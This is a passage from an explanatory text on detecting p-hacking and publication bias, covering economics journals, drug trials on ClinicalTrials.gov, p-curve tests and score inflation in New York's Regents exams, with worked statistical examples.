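If researchers p-hack when they have room to choose, the surplus should be largest for the methods that give them the most choices. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2018), in *Methods Matter*, compared four ways of estimating cause and effect:

- A randomised trial assigns people to a treatment by chance.
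- A regression discontinuity study compares people just on either side of a threshold, such as the income limit for a benefit.
- A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group that it did not.
- An instrumental variables study relies on an outside influence that affects the outcome only through the cause of interest. To find out how schooling affects earnings, for example, a researcher might use the distance from a child's home to the nearest college.

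An economist using instrumental variables must choose the instrument, the control variables and the sample, and can often defend several options for each. A randomised trial leaves fewer choices once it has started.

The sample contained 13,440 tests from 308 articles published in 25 leading journals in 2015. For the caliper test, the team kept the 3,171 tests with z-statistics between 1.46 and 2.46. They also measured the shortage of results between 1.00 and 1.65, using a counterfactual distribution like the one in *Star Wars*.

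| Method | Chance of p below 0.05, compared with randomised trials | Chance of landing on the passing side in the caliper test, compared with randomised trials | Results misallocated between z = 1.00 and 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | – | – | 12.6% |
| Regression discontinuity | No clear difference | No clear difference | 9.8% |
| Difference-in-differences | About 13 points higher | Somewhat higher, but only in some versions of the analysis | About 18% |
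| Instrumental variables | About 18 points higher | 7 to 9 points higher | 23.8% |

Instrumental variables studies also stood out at the 10 per cent significance threshold, but the methods did not differ at the 1 per cent threshold. The histogram for instrumental variables peaked near 1.96, while the one for regression discontinuity studies fell more or less smoothly from zero.

The bands in this caliper test extend 0.5 on each side of the threshold, about 25 per cent of its value. With bands that wide, honest studies with different power can differ by far more than 9 points. If economists tend to use instrumental variables on questions with larger effects relative to the standard error, some of the gap could arise without strategic testing. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes acknowledge that the methods may suit different questions, but argue that this could explain a different number of significant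 results overall, not a difference confined to results near the threshold. Their argument is stronger for a sharp peak at 1.96 than for a count in wide bands.

Editors could also treat the methods differently. A trial that finds no effect may still get into a good journal because it was expensive and well designed, while an author with an insignificant instrumental variables estimate may not bother to submit it. The insignificant estimates would then be missing because they were never submitted, even if nobody had p-hacked.

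The 2020 version in the *American Economic Review* extended the sample to more than 21,000 tests and again found the most serious problems with instrumental variables. It found no evidence that the five most prestigious journals differed from the others, or that the problems were lessening over time.

### False spikes from rounding

Economists usually print a coefficient and its standard error to two or three decimals, so an analyst calculating the z-statistic has to divide one rounded number by the other. Suppose an article reports a coefficient of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. The z-statistic appears to be 2, just past the threshold. But the unrounded coefficient could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025 and the standard error anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the real z-statistic could be between 1 and 5.

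These errors don't cancel out, because the ratio of two small whole numbers is often exactly 2. Coefficients of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 with respective standard errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 all give that ratio. When both figures are reported to two decimals and the standard error is between 0.01 and 0.07, no coefficient gives a z-statistic between 1.862 and 1.96, the failing half of the 5 per cent band. The closest values are 13/7, or 1.857, which is below the band, and 2, which is in the passing half. In a caliper test on such results, every one within the band would therefore fall in the passing half, even if nobody had manipulated anything.

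Wider bands are less vulnerable because they include other ratios of small whole numbers. A 10 per cent band, for example, reaches down to 1.764 and so includes 9/5. Brodeur, Lé and colleagues had dealt with the problem in *Star Wars* by replacing each rounded number with a random one from the range that would round to it, which spreads the spike at 2 over the neighbouring values.

In a 2022 comment in the *American Economic Review*, Sebastian Kranz and Peter Pütz objected that rounding had distorted the results of *Methods Matter*. When they reanalysed the data with a new adjustment for rounding errors, the evidence of p-hacking at the 5 per cent threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences studies but remained for instrumental variables. The results at the 1 and 10 per cent thresholds changed little. Kranz and Pütz also questioned both methods that the 2020 article had used to estimate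 what the distribution would look like without publication bias.

Brodeur, Cook and Heyes replied in the same issue that the comment had confirmed all their results except the weakest one. They noted that, after the adjustment, difference-in-differences studies showed less bunching at the 5 per cent threshold but more at the 10 per cent threshold. The two sides agree about instrumental variables, and the case against difference-in-differences is weaker than it first seemed.

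### Before and after peer review

Published articles cannot show whether the surplus arose before or after submission. *Star Wars* cites research by Annie Franco and colleagues, who followed social science studies from the start and found that most selection happens before submission, because authors don't write up their null results. Journals can still cause this selection indirectly if authors expect them to reject null results.

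*Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) examined manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, including rejected ones, and found that results were already bunched just past the significance thresholds at submission. Editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results without sending them to reviewers, while reviewers tended to favour significant results. These tendencies largely offset each other, so peer review as a whole changed the distribution little. Editors and reviewers therefore seem unlikely to create the surplus by discarding near misses. The study leaves open how much of the bunching comes from p-hacking and how much from authors withholding results that missed the thresholds.

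Preregistration is supposed to limit both p-hacking and publication bias. A researcher registers a study publicly before it begins, sometimes with a pre-analysis plan that fixes the outcomes, sample and statistical model. Brodeur, Cook, Hartley and Heyes (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, compared 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics. Registration alone made no clear difference. Trials with a pre-analysis plan showed fewer signs of both problems, presumably because researchers who only register can still choose their analysis later.

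### Tests based on the shape of the p-curve

The caliper test can mislead when the distribution of z-statistics would slope across the threshold even without p-hacking. The slope of the p-curve, the distribution of p-values, is more predictable. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2021) proved in *Detecting p-hacking* that, for most common tests, the p-curve without p-hacking never rises as p increases, whatever the true effects are.

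The simplest case is a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction only. Let h be the true effect divided by the standard error, and let z(p) be the z-statistic that gives a p-value of p. If h is zero, all p-values are equally likely and the p-curve is flat at 1. Otherwise, its height is the density of z(p) when the true effect is h, divided by its density when there is no effect:

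g(p) = φ(z(p) − h) / φ(z(p)) = exp(h·z(p) − h²/2)

The z-statistic z(p) falls as p rises, so g(p) also falls whenever h is positive. With h = 1, g(p) is 6.2 at p = 0.01, 3.1 at 0.05 and 2.2 at 0.10. A real literature contains a mixture of effects, so its curve is an average of curves that fall or stay flat, and that average cannot rise. If p-values become more common as they approach 0.05 from below, something other than honest testing must explain it.

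This avoids the caliper test's difficulty with well-powered studies. At 80 per cent power, z-statistics from honest testing are still becoming more common at 1.96, while the p-curve is falling at 0.05, because equally wide bands of z-statistics correspond to bands of p-values with different widths.

The p-curve can rise even without p-hacking if researchers use one-sided tests to check whether drugs help, and many of the drugs actually do harm. It can also rise if the test results can take only a few values.

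P-hacking can leave a p-curve that never rises, so Elliott and colleagues derived stricter conditions for t-tests, the usual way of testing a single regression coefficient. One is complete monotonicity. Without p-hacking, the p-curve must flatten out as it falls, the flattening must itself slow down, and so on for every further derivative. Suppose a p-curve declines gently up to 0.05, drops steeply there and then declines gently again. It never rises, so the basic test wouldn't flag it. But a p-curve can't become steeper as p increases unless there is p-hacking, so the stricter test can detect the drop.

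The other condition is an upper limit on the height of the curve. For a given p, the formula for g(p) is largest when h equals z(p), which gives

g(p) ≤ exp(z(p)²/2)

At p = 0.05 in a one-sided test, z(p) is 1.645 and the limit is about 3.9. Without p-hacking, at most about 0.8 per cent of all p-values can therefore fall between 0.049 and 0.051, even if every study had the effect most likely to produce them. Comparing p-values with the limit can also reveal p-hacking that moves the whole curve towards zero and leaves no hump, as when researchers always report the smallest of several p-values.

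Elliott and colleagues applied their tests to two large collections of p-values and found evidence of p-hacking where older tests had found none. When journals also select which results to publish, the tests can reject only the combined hypothesis that there was neither p-hacking nor publication bias.

### When samples are very large

All these tests need results near the threshold, and research on how much schoolchildren fell behind during the pandemic has very few. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* reanalysed 291 estimates from 42 studies in 15 countries. Many came from national school records or commercial learning platforms. The median sample had 50,000 pupils, and the largest had almost 11 million.

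Learning losses are negative numbers, so the threshold is −1.96 and the passing side lies below it. Only three of the 291 estimates were within 0.10 of the threshold, one on the passing side and two on the failing side. Bands of 0.40 contained 16 estimates, 11 of them on the passing side. If each estimate were equally likely to fall on either side, 11 or more would pass about one time in ten. The imbalance is weakly significant in the study's own calculation, which accounts for some estimates coming from the same underlying study, but it shrinks when the bands widen to 0.50.

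The p-curve was not useful either. Sixty-one p-values were so small that the computer stored them as zero, and about 175 more were below 0.001. The median absolute z-statistic was 11, and the largest was 1,775.

In the biggest studies, the standard error was around 0.0002 standard deviations of pupils' test scores, so even a loss of 0.0004 would be statistically significant. Pupils normally gain about 0.40 standard deviations in a school year, so a loss that small is a thousandth of a year's learning, or less than a fifth of a school day. A researcher with that much data does not need to p-hack to reach significance.

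Such a researcher might still prefer a large loss to a small one, and could get it by choosing among analyses, without any result coming near the threshold. The same study did find signs of selective reporting using other methods, which examine how the estimates vary with their precision. Correcting for it reduced the average loss from about 0.14 to 0.12 standard deviations, or from roughly 35 to 30 per cent of a school year.

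## Drug trials: a jump among small sponsors but no spike

Drug trials offer a clearer test of strategic reporting than journals do, because the rewards are larger and no editor chooses which results to show. Companies look for a first sign of benefit from a promising drug in phase II, usually in a few hundred patients, and try to confirm it in phase III in a few thousand (Medical Xpress, *Why we should trust registered clinical trials*, 2020). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on phase III when it decides whether a company may sell the drug. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) cites an estimate that companies spend about $1.4 billion per approved drug.

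Each trial has one or more primary outcomes, such as survival, which largely determine whether it counts as a success. Most trials also measure secondary outcomes, which help doctors interpret the main result but matter less for approval. If money drives strategic testing, its signs should be strongest in the primary outcomes of phase III trials.

The results come from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the US government. The sponsor, meaning the company, university or agency responsible for a trial, enters the results. Journals therefore can't keep results out of the registry by rejecting them, though sponsors can still leave some out.

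### Testing for a jump without a histogram

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2019), in *P-Hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, collected 12,621 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,977 phase II and phase III drug trials. The trials measured everything from blood pressure to tumour growth, so the p-value was the only figure they could compare across all of them. They converted each one into an absolute z-statistic:

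z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2)

Here Φ⁻¹(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. A p-value of 0.20 becomes 1.28, 0.05 becomes 1.96 and 0.03 becomes 2.17. The conversion treats every p-value as if it came from the same kind of two-sided test, which isn't strictly true. It is useful because the density of p-values bends sharply around 0.05, which is easy to mistake for a jump, whereas the density of z-statistics is nearly straight around 1.96.

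Calculating z-statistics from p-values also avoids the false spike at 2 that rounded coefficients cause in economics. Trials that count deaths or recoveries can produce only certain z-statistics, but *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) argues that this should not create a sharp break when an analyst pools trials of many sizes.

Adda and colleagues used a newer version of McCrary's density discontinuity test, developed by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma. It doesn't need the histogram that McCrary's test starts with, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a bin width. It works from the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of results at or below each z-statistic. The slope of that distribution at any point is the density. Suppose the share rises from 0.50 to 0.53 between z-statistics of 1.86 and 1.96, and from 0.530 to 0.575 over the next 0.10. The density is then about 0.30 on the failing side and 0.45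 on the passing side. The test fits a smooth curve on each side, compares the two slopes at 1.96, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. It uses the data to set the range of z-statistics each fit covers.

Sponsors reported almost a third of the p-values only as below 0.001 or 0.0001. The test leaves these out, which matters little because they are far from the threshold.

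### Where the jump appeared

The table gives the p-value of the test for each group, so a low number is evidence of a jump.

| Sponsor | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, public agencies and other non-industry sponsors | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Ten largest companies | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Smaller companies | 0.20 | 0.032 |

Only the smaller companies' phase III trials had a statistically significant jump, with the density 0.166 higher on the passing side of the threshold than on the failing side. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies may have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose. But "smaller" means outside the top ten by revenue, which includes Amgen and AstraZeneca, so the team tried 56 ways of dividing the companies. The large companies never showed a significant jump in either phase. For the smaller companies' phase III trials, the jump's p-value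 was usually below 0.05 and never above 0.146.

If companies had nudged failed results just past 1.96, the density would spike there and fall again soon afterwards. The team repeated the test at 2.01 and 2.46 and found no such fall. The density stayed high, as it would if sponsors had withheld failures or run new trials after them.

The evidence for the jump is not very strong. If none of the six groups in the table had a real jump, the chance that at least one would give a p-value as low as 0.032 is about 18 per cent. Converting the trials' p-values as if they came from one-sided tests raises the p-value for the smaller companies' jump to 0.076. When the team pooled all the companies' phase III trials, the estimated jump was only 0.031, although the two groups' separate estimates average about 0.10, probably because the test fitted its curves over a different stretch of the pooled data.

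Secondary outcomes showed no comparable pattern, as the financial explanation predicts, but the contrast is less clear than the article's main text suggests. The test gave a p-value of 0.06 for secondary outcomes in the smaller companies' phase III trials. That sample was more than seven times as large as the one for primary outcomes, so the test could detect a much smaller jump.

Results of failed trials can be missing even if no one meant to hide them. Under the rules that applied to most of these trials, a sponsor had to post results only if the FDA had approved the product. A small company whose only drug failed could abandon it and never have to post the results. A large company probably tests more drugs that are already on sale, so it would have to report more of its failures. The law could therefore have produced some of the jump. Compliance was also poor. Adda and colleagues cite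 an evaluation under later, stricter rules, in which only 64.5 per cent of industry-sponsored trials had reported any results, and they note that some sponsors may not have taken the time.

### The spike that Colgate-Palmolive almost caused

The absence of a spike depended on excluding one sponsor, Colgate-Palmolive, which had entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results. All 137 convert to a z-statistic of 1.96, the significance threshold. The dataset that Decker and Ottaviani later assembled without this company had only 254 results within 0.05 of that threshold on either side, so adding 137 at a single point would have created a large spike.

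Adda and colleagues concluded that the company had meant "0.05 or less" and dropped its trials. Someone inventing significant results would be unlikely to report the same borderline value nine times in ten, and a real distribution of p-values could not look like that either. Invented numbers and careless data entry can produce identical spikes in a pooled histogram, so an analyst needs to know who reported each result. The team also removed one trial that listed 211 p-values for primary outcomes, when the median trial listed one.

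### Dropping weak drugs before phase III

Company trials also showed a suspicious rise in the share of primary results that were significant, from 45.7 per cent in phase II to 70.6 per cent in phase III. For non-industry sponsors the share barely changed, from 34.7 to 34.8 per cent.

Selective continuation can cause such an increase without any misreporting. Suppose 100 drugs finish phase II, half of them with significant results, and companies continue with 40 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures. Twenty successes and ten failures go on to phase III. If every drug repeats its earlier result, two-thirds of the phase III results will be significant, up from half in phase II. An AI developer that shelved models after worrying early test results would improve its later results in the same way. For drugs, the practice saves money and spares patients from trials of treatments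 that probably don't work.

To measure it, Adda and colleagues had to find out which drugs continued. Companies use different names for the same drug and fill in the registry's forms inconsistently, so the team read the phase II protocols one by one and identified the main treatment in 1,773 trials. They counted a trial as continued if the registry contained a phase III trial of the same drug for the same condition that started later, whether or not it had posted results. A third of the companies' phase II trials had a match.

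They then estimated how the chance of continuing, P, depended on the phase II z-statistic:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = a + b·z + controls

The controls included the number of patients, the medical condition, the year of completion and whether the trial used a placebo. The estimate of b was 0.404 for the ten largest companies and 0.266 for the smaller ones. An increase of 1 in the z-statistic therefore multiplied the odds of continuing by about 1.5 at the largest companies and 1.3 at the smaller ones. The largest companies were also more selective overall, perhaps because they had more drugs to fund from a single budget.

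Finally, the team weighted each phase II result by its estimated chance of continuing to phase III. This gave the share of significant results they would expect in phase III from selective continuation alone.

| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in phase II | 46.0% | 49.9% |
| Predicted for phase III | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| Actually significant in phase III | 67.9% | 75.7% |
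| Increase from phase II to phase III | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Part explained by selective continuation | 85% | 29% |
| Unexplained | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

For all companies together, this calculation gives 48.1 per cent significant in phase II and 72.1 per cent in phase III. These shares are slightly higher than those above, probably because they come from smoothed density estimates. The standard error of the unexplained part is 5.3 points for the largest companies and 4.3 for the smaller ones. The largest companies' figure is therefore compatible with no misreporting, but also with an excess of more than 10 points. Across the 56 definitions of a large company, selective continuation explained 57 to 101 per cent of the increase for large companies and 19 to 44 per cent for small ones.

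### Does a drug get the same z-statistic in phase III?

The prediction assumes that a drug's expected z-statistic in phase III equals the z-statistic from a similar phase II trial. There are reasons to expect the phase III figure to be either lower or higher.

It could be lower because a drug that did well in phase II probably did so partly by luck. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, analysed 23,747 results from the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical trials. They estimated that a barely significant result overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

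Phase III trials could have higher z-statistics because they enrol more patients, which shrinks the standard error. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* models trials that measure the time until an event such as death. In these trials the standard error is 2/√d, where d is the number of events, so for the same treatment effect, a trial with four times as many events has twice the expected z-statistic.

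If a phase II trial has a z-statistic of 1.96 and overstates the effect by a factor of 1.7, the true effect is about 1.15 standard errors. A phase III trial would then have an expected z-statistic of 1.15 with the same number of patients, 2.0 with three times as many, and 3.6 with ten times as many. The assumption therefore holds for borderline results if phase III is about three times as large as phase II. The typical sizes that Medical Xpress gives suggest a ratio closer to ten. The overstatement may also be smaller than 1.7 for drugs that companies are seriously developing. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) examined 178 placebo-controlled phase III trials and estimated that borderline results overstated the effect by a factor of about 1.15. If phase II trials were that reliable, a phase III trial would need only about 1.3 times as many patients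 to match the phase II z-statistic.

Larger trials could plausibly explain the whole 18.4-point increase. If the true effects of the smaller companies' drugs follow a bell curve around zero, raising the share of significant results from 57.3 to 75.7 per cent takes about 3.5 times as many patients. If all the drugs are equally effective, it takes only about 1.5 times as many.

But the largest companies also run bigger trials in phase III, and their results were only 3.4 points better than predicted, so something must have offset the gain from size. Phase III trials may measure harder outcomes, such as survival instead of a change in a blood test, or compare the drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo. If these differences lowered the smaller companies' results by as much, the 18.4 points still need another explanation, but nobody has shown that they did. A small company short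 of money might run a particularly small phase II trial and then find a partner to pay for a full-sized phase III. Adda and colleagues accounted for phase II enrolment when they estimated the chance of continuing, but not when they predicted the phase III result.

Mistakes in linking the trials could also inflate the unexplained part. If the team missed some continuations or matched the wrong trials, phase II results would seem to affect the decision to continue less than they did, and the method would underestimate the role of selective continuation.

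The jump doesn't depend on this assumption, because enrolling more patients raises z-statistics without creating a break at 1.96. The size of the jump also gives a rough check on the 18.4 points. If withholding failures alone raised the significant share from 57.3 to 75.7 per cent, the smaller companies must have withheld 57 per cent of their failures. If they withheld near misses as often as other failures, the density just above the threshold would be 2.3 times the density just below it. A jump of 0.166 would then imply a density of about 0.13 just below the threshold. That seems too low so close to the threshold, because almost all the exact z-statistics lie between 0 and 3.29, where the average density is about 0.30. Withheld failures therefore probably account for only part of the 18.4 points, although the estimate of the jump is imprecise.

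### Does registering a trial in advance help?

Medical Xpress quotes Ottaviani's explanation for the missing spike: "We think that the registration process is key for transparency." The first study could not test this because all its trials were in the registry. Registries also differ from journals in other ways, and Faridani detected no selective reporting in large medical trials from the Cochrane database either.

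Decker and Ottaviani compared preregistered trials, which sponsors had registered by the day the first patient enrolled, to trials registered later. The law lets sponsors register up to 21 days after the first patient enrolls. The sample contained 10,120 exact p-values for primary outcomes, from 3,604 preregistered trials and 1,206 others.

The jump is the difference between the logarithms of the densities on either side of the threshold, as in McCrary's test. For trials without preregistration it was 0.54 (p = 0.047), which means the density was about 72 per cent higher on the passing side. For preregistered trials it was 0.18 (p = 0.266), or about 20 per cent higher. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group.

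The jump among late registrations came almost entirely from trials whose sponsors had waited more than a tenth of the trial's duration to register. A sponsor who registers a few days late has probably just forgotten, while one who waits for months may already have seen some data. However, the jump was not significant for either short or long delays alone.

A significant jump in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ. The gap between 0.54 and 0.18 has a standard error of roughly 0.32, so chance could easily have produced it. The caliper test compares the groups more directly. Among results within 0.2 of the threshold, 63.3 per cent were on the passing side in trials without preregistration, and the share was 8.6 points lower in preregistered trials, a difference significant at the 5 per cent level. The difference grew to about 12 points when Decker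 and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor and adjusted for features such as blinding, but was then significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Decker and Ottaviani chose the band width partly by looking at the histograms, which can make a result look stronger than it is, but they also published results for nine other widths. The simple comparison always favoured preregistered trials, but it was significant at the 5 per cent level for only four of the ten widths. Tests based on the p-curve did not show the same contrast. The preregistered trials failed the test for a curve that never rises and the others passed, partly because the preregistered sample was three times as large. Decker and Ottaviani trust these tests less because the p-curve bends so sharply near 0.05.

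The comparison left out most trials. Of 50,730 eligible trials in the registry, 43.5 per cent had posted any results and 9.5 per cent had posted an exact p-value for a primary outcome. Three-quarters of the trials in the sample were preregistered, compared with 43.5 per cent of those without posted results. Preregistration may be rarer still outside the registry. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, cites an estimate that only 21 per cent of randomised trials published between 2005 and 2017 had been registered in advance.

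ClinicalTrials.gov also doesn't require a full analysis plan, and sponsors can edit an entry at any time, including its primary outcome. Ottaviani (2024), in *Some Economics of Clinical Trials*, presented early results from a project with Decker and Marta Maxia on such edits. They trained a language model on 1,005 trials that people had already classified, and used it to find major changes, such as dropping a primary outcome or swapping it with a secondary one. The model was right about 79 per cent of the time, and it flagged about a third of the 4,810 trials.

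The jump was 0.49 (p = 0.049) among preregistered trials with a flagged change to the registered outcome, and −0.25, not significantly different from zero, among those without one. If the pattern holds up, preregistration mainly helps when the sponsor keeps to the outcome it registered. The registry stores every earlier version of an entry, so anyone can check whether the outcome changed, but its main page shows only the latest version.

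## New York school exams: regrading only those who narrowly failed

Until 2011, marks in New York State's high school exams had both a jump at the threshold and a spike beside it, whereas the drug trial results had only the jump. Pupils take these exams, called the Regents, in subjects such as algebra, biology and US history, and get a mark from 0 to 100. They once needed at least 55 in each of five core subjects for the basic diploma and at least 65 for a more prestigious one. The state then phased out the basic diploma, and most pupils who started high school in 2008 or later needed at least 65 in all five.

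Teachers graded the exams of pupils at their own school, and the state did little to check the grading. King (2010), in *Update on Actions Taken to Respond to the Findings and Recommendations*, reported that four officials oversaw the grading of more than two million exams a year, and that each could spend about a tenth of their time on it.

State rules required a second grading of any maths or science paper that scored between 60 and 64, with different teachers marking the open-ended answers. Principals could order the same for papers between 50 and 54. A paper that scored 65 or 66 kept its mark. *State Ends A Practice Of Rescoring Regents Tests* (2011), a New York Times report, explains that the rule was meant to prevent anyone from being denied a diploma because of a grading mistake. But schools began rereading papers that had narrowly failed in every subject, and teachers called the search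 for extra points "scrubbing".

### Why an honest second look still favours passing

Rechecking only the failures biases the results even if every teacher grades honestly. Suppose each grading is correct half the time, two points too low a quarter of the time, and two points too high a quarter of the time. Teachers grade 400 papers that deserve 64 and 400 that deserve 66. At first, grading errors cause 100 of the weaker papers to pass and 100 of the better ones to fail, so the total number of passes doesn't change.

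Other teachers then regrade the 400 failures from scratch, and the second mark replaces the first. Of the 100 papers that deserved 66, 75 now pass, but so do 75 of the 300 that deserved to fail.

| Procedure | Wrongful passes | Wrongful failures | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grading | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Second grading for failures only | 175 | 25 | 550 |
| Three gradings for everyone, majority decides | about 62 | about 62 | 400 |

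The second grading leaves the total number of errors at 200 but turns most of the wrongful failures into wrongful passes. Regrading only the narrow failures amounts to retesting once after a failure, so it produces a jump at the threshold. The effect would be smaller in a real school, because a second grader may misjudge a vague essay in the same way as the first.

Honest regrading doesn't fully explain the New York marks, though. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, point out that it should lower some marks and raise others well past 65. It should therefore produce extra exam papers just below the regraded range as well as above it, but the distribution was smooth just below 50. In maths and science, where teachers could usually add points one at a time, almost all the extra papers had exactly 55 or 65.

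English papers provide another check, because one more point on an essay typically raised the final mark by four. Honest corrections would have moved some papers from 60 to 64 and partly refilled the gap there. But 64 was, if anything, emptier than the marks below it. Teachers seem to have mostly left papers marked 60 alone, since one extra essay point would not have made them pass. Dee and colleagues accept that all this could be called correcting errors, but the teachers would have been correcting only errors that hurt the pupil, and only until the paper passed.

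### Estimating how many marks teachers raised

The spike is visible in the raw counts. *Rules and Discretion in the Evaluation of Students and Schools* (Dee, Jacob and colleagues, 2011), an early draft of the study, reports that 395 pupils across the state scored 64 in US history in June 2009, while 6,412 scored 65. Estimating how many of those passes were really failures requires a counterfactual distribution of scores. For the final version, Dee and colleagues used 1,629,910 core exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They counted only each pupil's first attempt at a subject, because pupils who retake an exam until they pass can cause bunching even if teachers don't inflate scores.

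Dee and colleagues first removed spikes caused by the scoring system. Teachers use a chart to convert the points on a paper into a final mark, and sometimes two point totals convert to the same mark. In one biology exam, 1,820 pupils scored 77, about twice as many as scored 76 or 78, because 57 and 58 points both converted to 77. Dee and colleagues therefore divided the number of pupils at each mark by the number of point totals that converted to it.

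Next, the researchers chose two ranges of marks to leave out. They took the lower ends, 50 and 60, from the regrading rules. In maths and science, the ranges usually ended at 55 and 65. In English and social studies, the upper range ended at 67, 68 or 69, because a teacher who added one essay point to a 63 raised it to a 67.

They then fitted a smooth curve to the remaining marks:

F(s) = π₀ + π₁s + π₂s² + … + π₆s⁶ + λ(s)

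F(s) is the share of papers with mark s, apart from random error. The terms with π form the curve. The last term, λ(s), is zero for ordinary marks. Each left-out mark has its own value of λ, equal to the difference between its actual share and the curve, so these marks don't affect the curve's shape. Extending the curve across the left-out marks gives the counterfactual distribution.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 maths papers:

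| Mark | Papers predicted by the curve | Actual papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 8 | −8 |
| 61 | 17 | 9 | −8 |
| 62 | 18 | 10 | −8 |
| 63 | 18 | 10 | −8 |
| 64 | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| 65 | 20 | 62 | +42 |

There are 40 fewer papers than expected below the threshold and 42 more than expected at it. The two numbers should match, because a teacher who raises a mark moves the paper without removing it from the data. Dee and colleagues averaged the two figures to reduce noise, which here gives 41 papers, or 4.1 per cent of the total. That is about 47 per cent of the 88 papers that would otherwise have narrowly failed.

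In the real data, each additional paper missing just below the threshold went with an average of 0.99 additional papers at or just above it, though individual exams varied a good deal. The method didn't guarantee this match, so it is some evidence that the curve and the left-out ranges were about right.

Leaving out a different range of marks or fitting a different curve can change the estimate. If the analyst in the example left out only 64 and 65, the curve would pass close to the depleted marks from 60 to 63, and fewer papers would seem to be missing. Leaving out too many marks makes the curve depend more on guesswork, especially here, where only the marks from 56 to 59 separate the two gaps in a typical maths exam. Dee and colleagues widened the ranges slightly and found no significant surplus or shortage at the added marks. They chose a curve with six powers of s because a standard measure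 of fit improved up to the sixth power and worsened with the seventh.

The 2011 draft shows how much these choices can matter. In it, Dee and colleagues used a curve with four powers and left out marks from 50 to 65 in maths and science, and from 50 to 69 in the other subjects. They estimated that teachers had inflated 13 to 27 per cent of the marks in those ranges, depending on the subject, compared with 43.9 per cent in the final version. The draft used statewide marks from a single year, but much of the difference probably comes from its wider ranges, which include marks such as 57 and 58 in maths that nobody had a reason to raise. As a share of all papers, the estimates are closer, at 2.6 to 5.2 per cent in the draft and 5.7 per cent in the final version. In the draft, Dee and colleagues also forced the curve to contain the actual number of papers in the omitted range, so they could not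 use the match between missing and extra papers as a check.

The final estimate of 5.7 per cent, or roughly 93,000 papers, covers only the extra generosity near a threshold. It would miss teachers grading every paper two points too kindly, because the whole distribution would shift and stay smooth. There are signs that teachers were generous in general. The New York State Comptroller's *Oversight of Scoring Practices on Regents Examinations* (2009) describes a backcheck in which state experts regraded more than 5,600 papers from two June 2005 exams. On one exam, schools had given more points than the experts on 80 per cent of the papers and fewer on 5 per cent. On the other, the figures were 58 and 10 per cent. About a tenth of the selected schools never sent in their papers.

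### Who gained from the higher marks

Every type of pupil benefited, but some groups had more papers near a threshold. Teachers raised 6.6 per cent of all marks for Black and Hispanic pupils and 3.6 per cent for white and Asian pupils, but among papers near a threshold the shares were 43.2 and 46.7 per cent. Pupils with a disciplinary record or more than 20 absences were somewhat less likely to have a mark just below a threshold raised. That gap disappeared when Dee and colleagues shuffled the behaviour records at random among pupils in the same school, so it came from differences in how pupils were treated within schools. Teachers apparently considered what they knew about a pupil, which they would not need to do if they were only correcting grading errors.

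The school mattered more. At the 10th percentile of schools, teachers raised 24 per cent of near misses, compared with 56 per cent at the 90th. No sizeable group of schools avoided the practice.

Having a mark raised increased a pupil's chance of graduating by an estimated 16.7 percentage points, but reduced the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, perhaps because pupils who had to retake an exam learned the basics properly. The second estimate is less certain, since its z-statistic of 1.92 is just below the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96.

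### What happened when the rules changed

In February 2011, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times published analyses of the spike. In May, the state told schools to stop regrading, and the June exams were the first under the new rule. Grey and Slentz (2011), in *Proposals to improve integrity of the State's tests*, conceded that regrading "may have contributed to a statistically improbable grouping of scores" at 55 and 65. They recommended that teachers also stop grading their own pupils' exams, starting in the 2012–13 school year. New York City went further by having teachers from other schools grade the exams at central sites. About half of its high schools tried this in June 2012, and the rest followed in 2013.

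The table gives the estimated share of near misses at the 65 threshold that teachers raised to a pass. The 2010 figures are higher than the average of 43.9 per cent partly because that average includes the 55 threshold, which mattered less and less over the period.

| June exams | Rules | Schools that tried central grading in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Regrading allowed, local grading | 73.2% | 62.4% |
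| 2011 | No regrading, local grading | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | No regrading, central grading in the first group only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | No regrading, central grading everywhere | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The spike's decline after the change of grader is stronger evidence than the spike alone, which could have come from an oddity in the exam, from pupils who studied just enough to pass, or from a badly fitting curve. The exams still had a threshold at 65 in 2012, and pupils still wanted to reach it, so a spike caused by their own efforts would have survived the change. A badly fitting curve would have produced a false spike both before and after it. The decline is also visible in the raw counts, which don't depend on a fitted curve. According to Chalkbeat's *City* (2012), the share of the city's exams with a mark of exactly 65 fell from 7 per cent in 2010 to between 4 and 4.5 per cent in 2011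 and 3.5 per cent in 2012.

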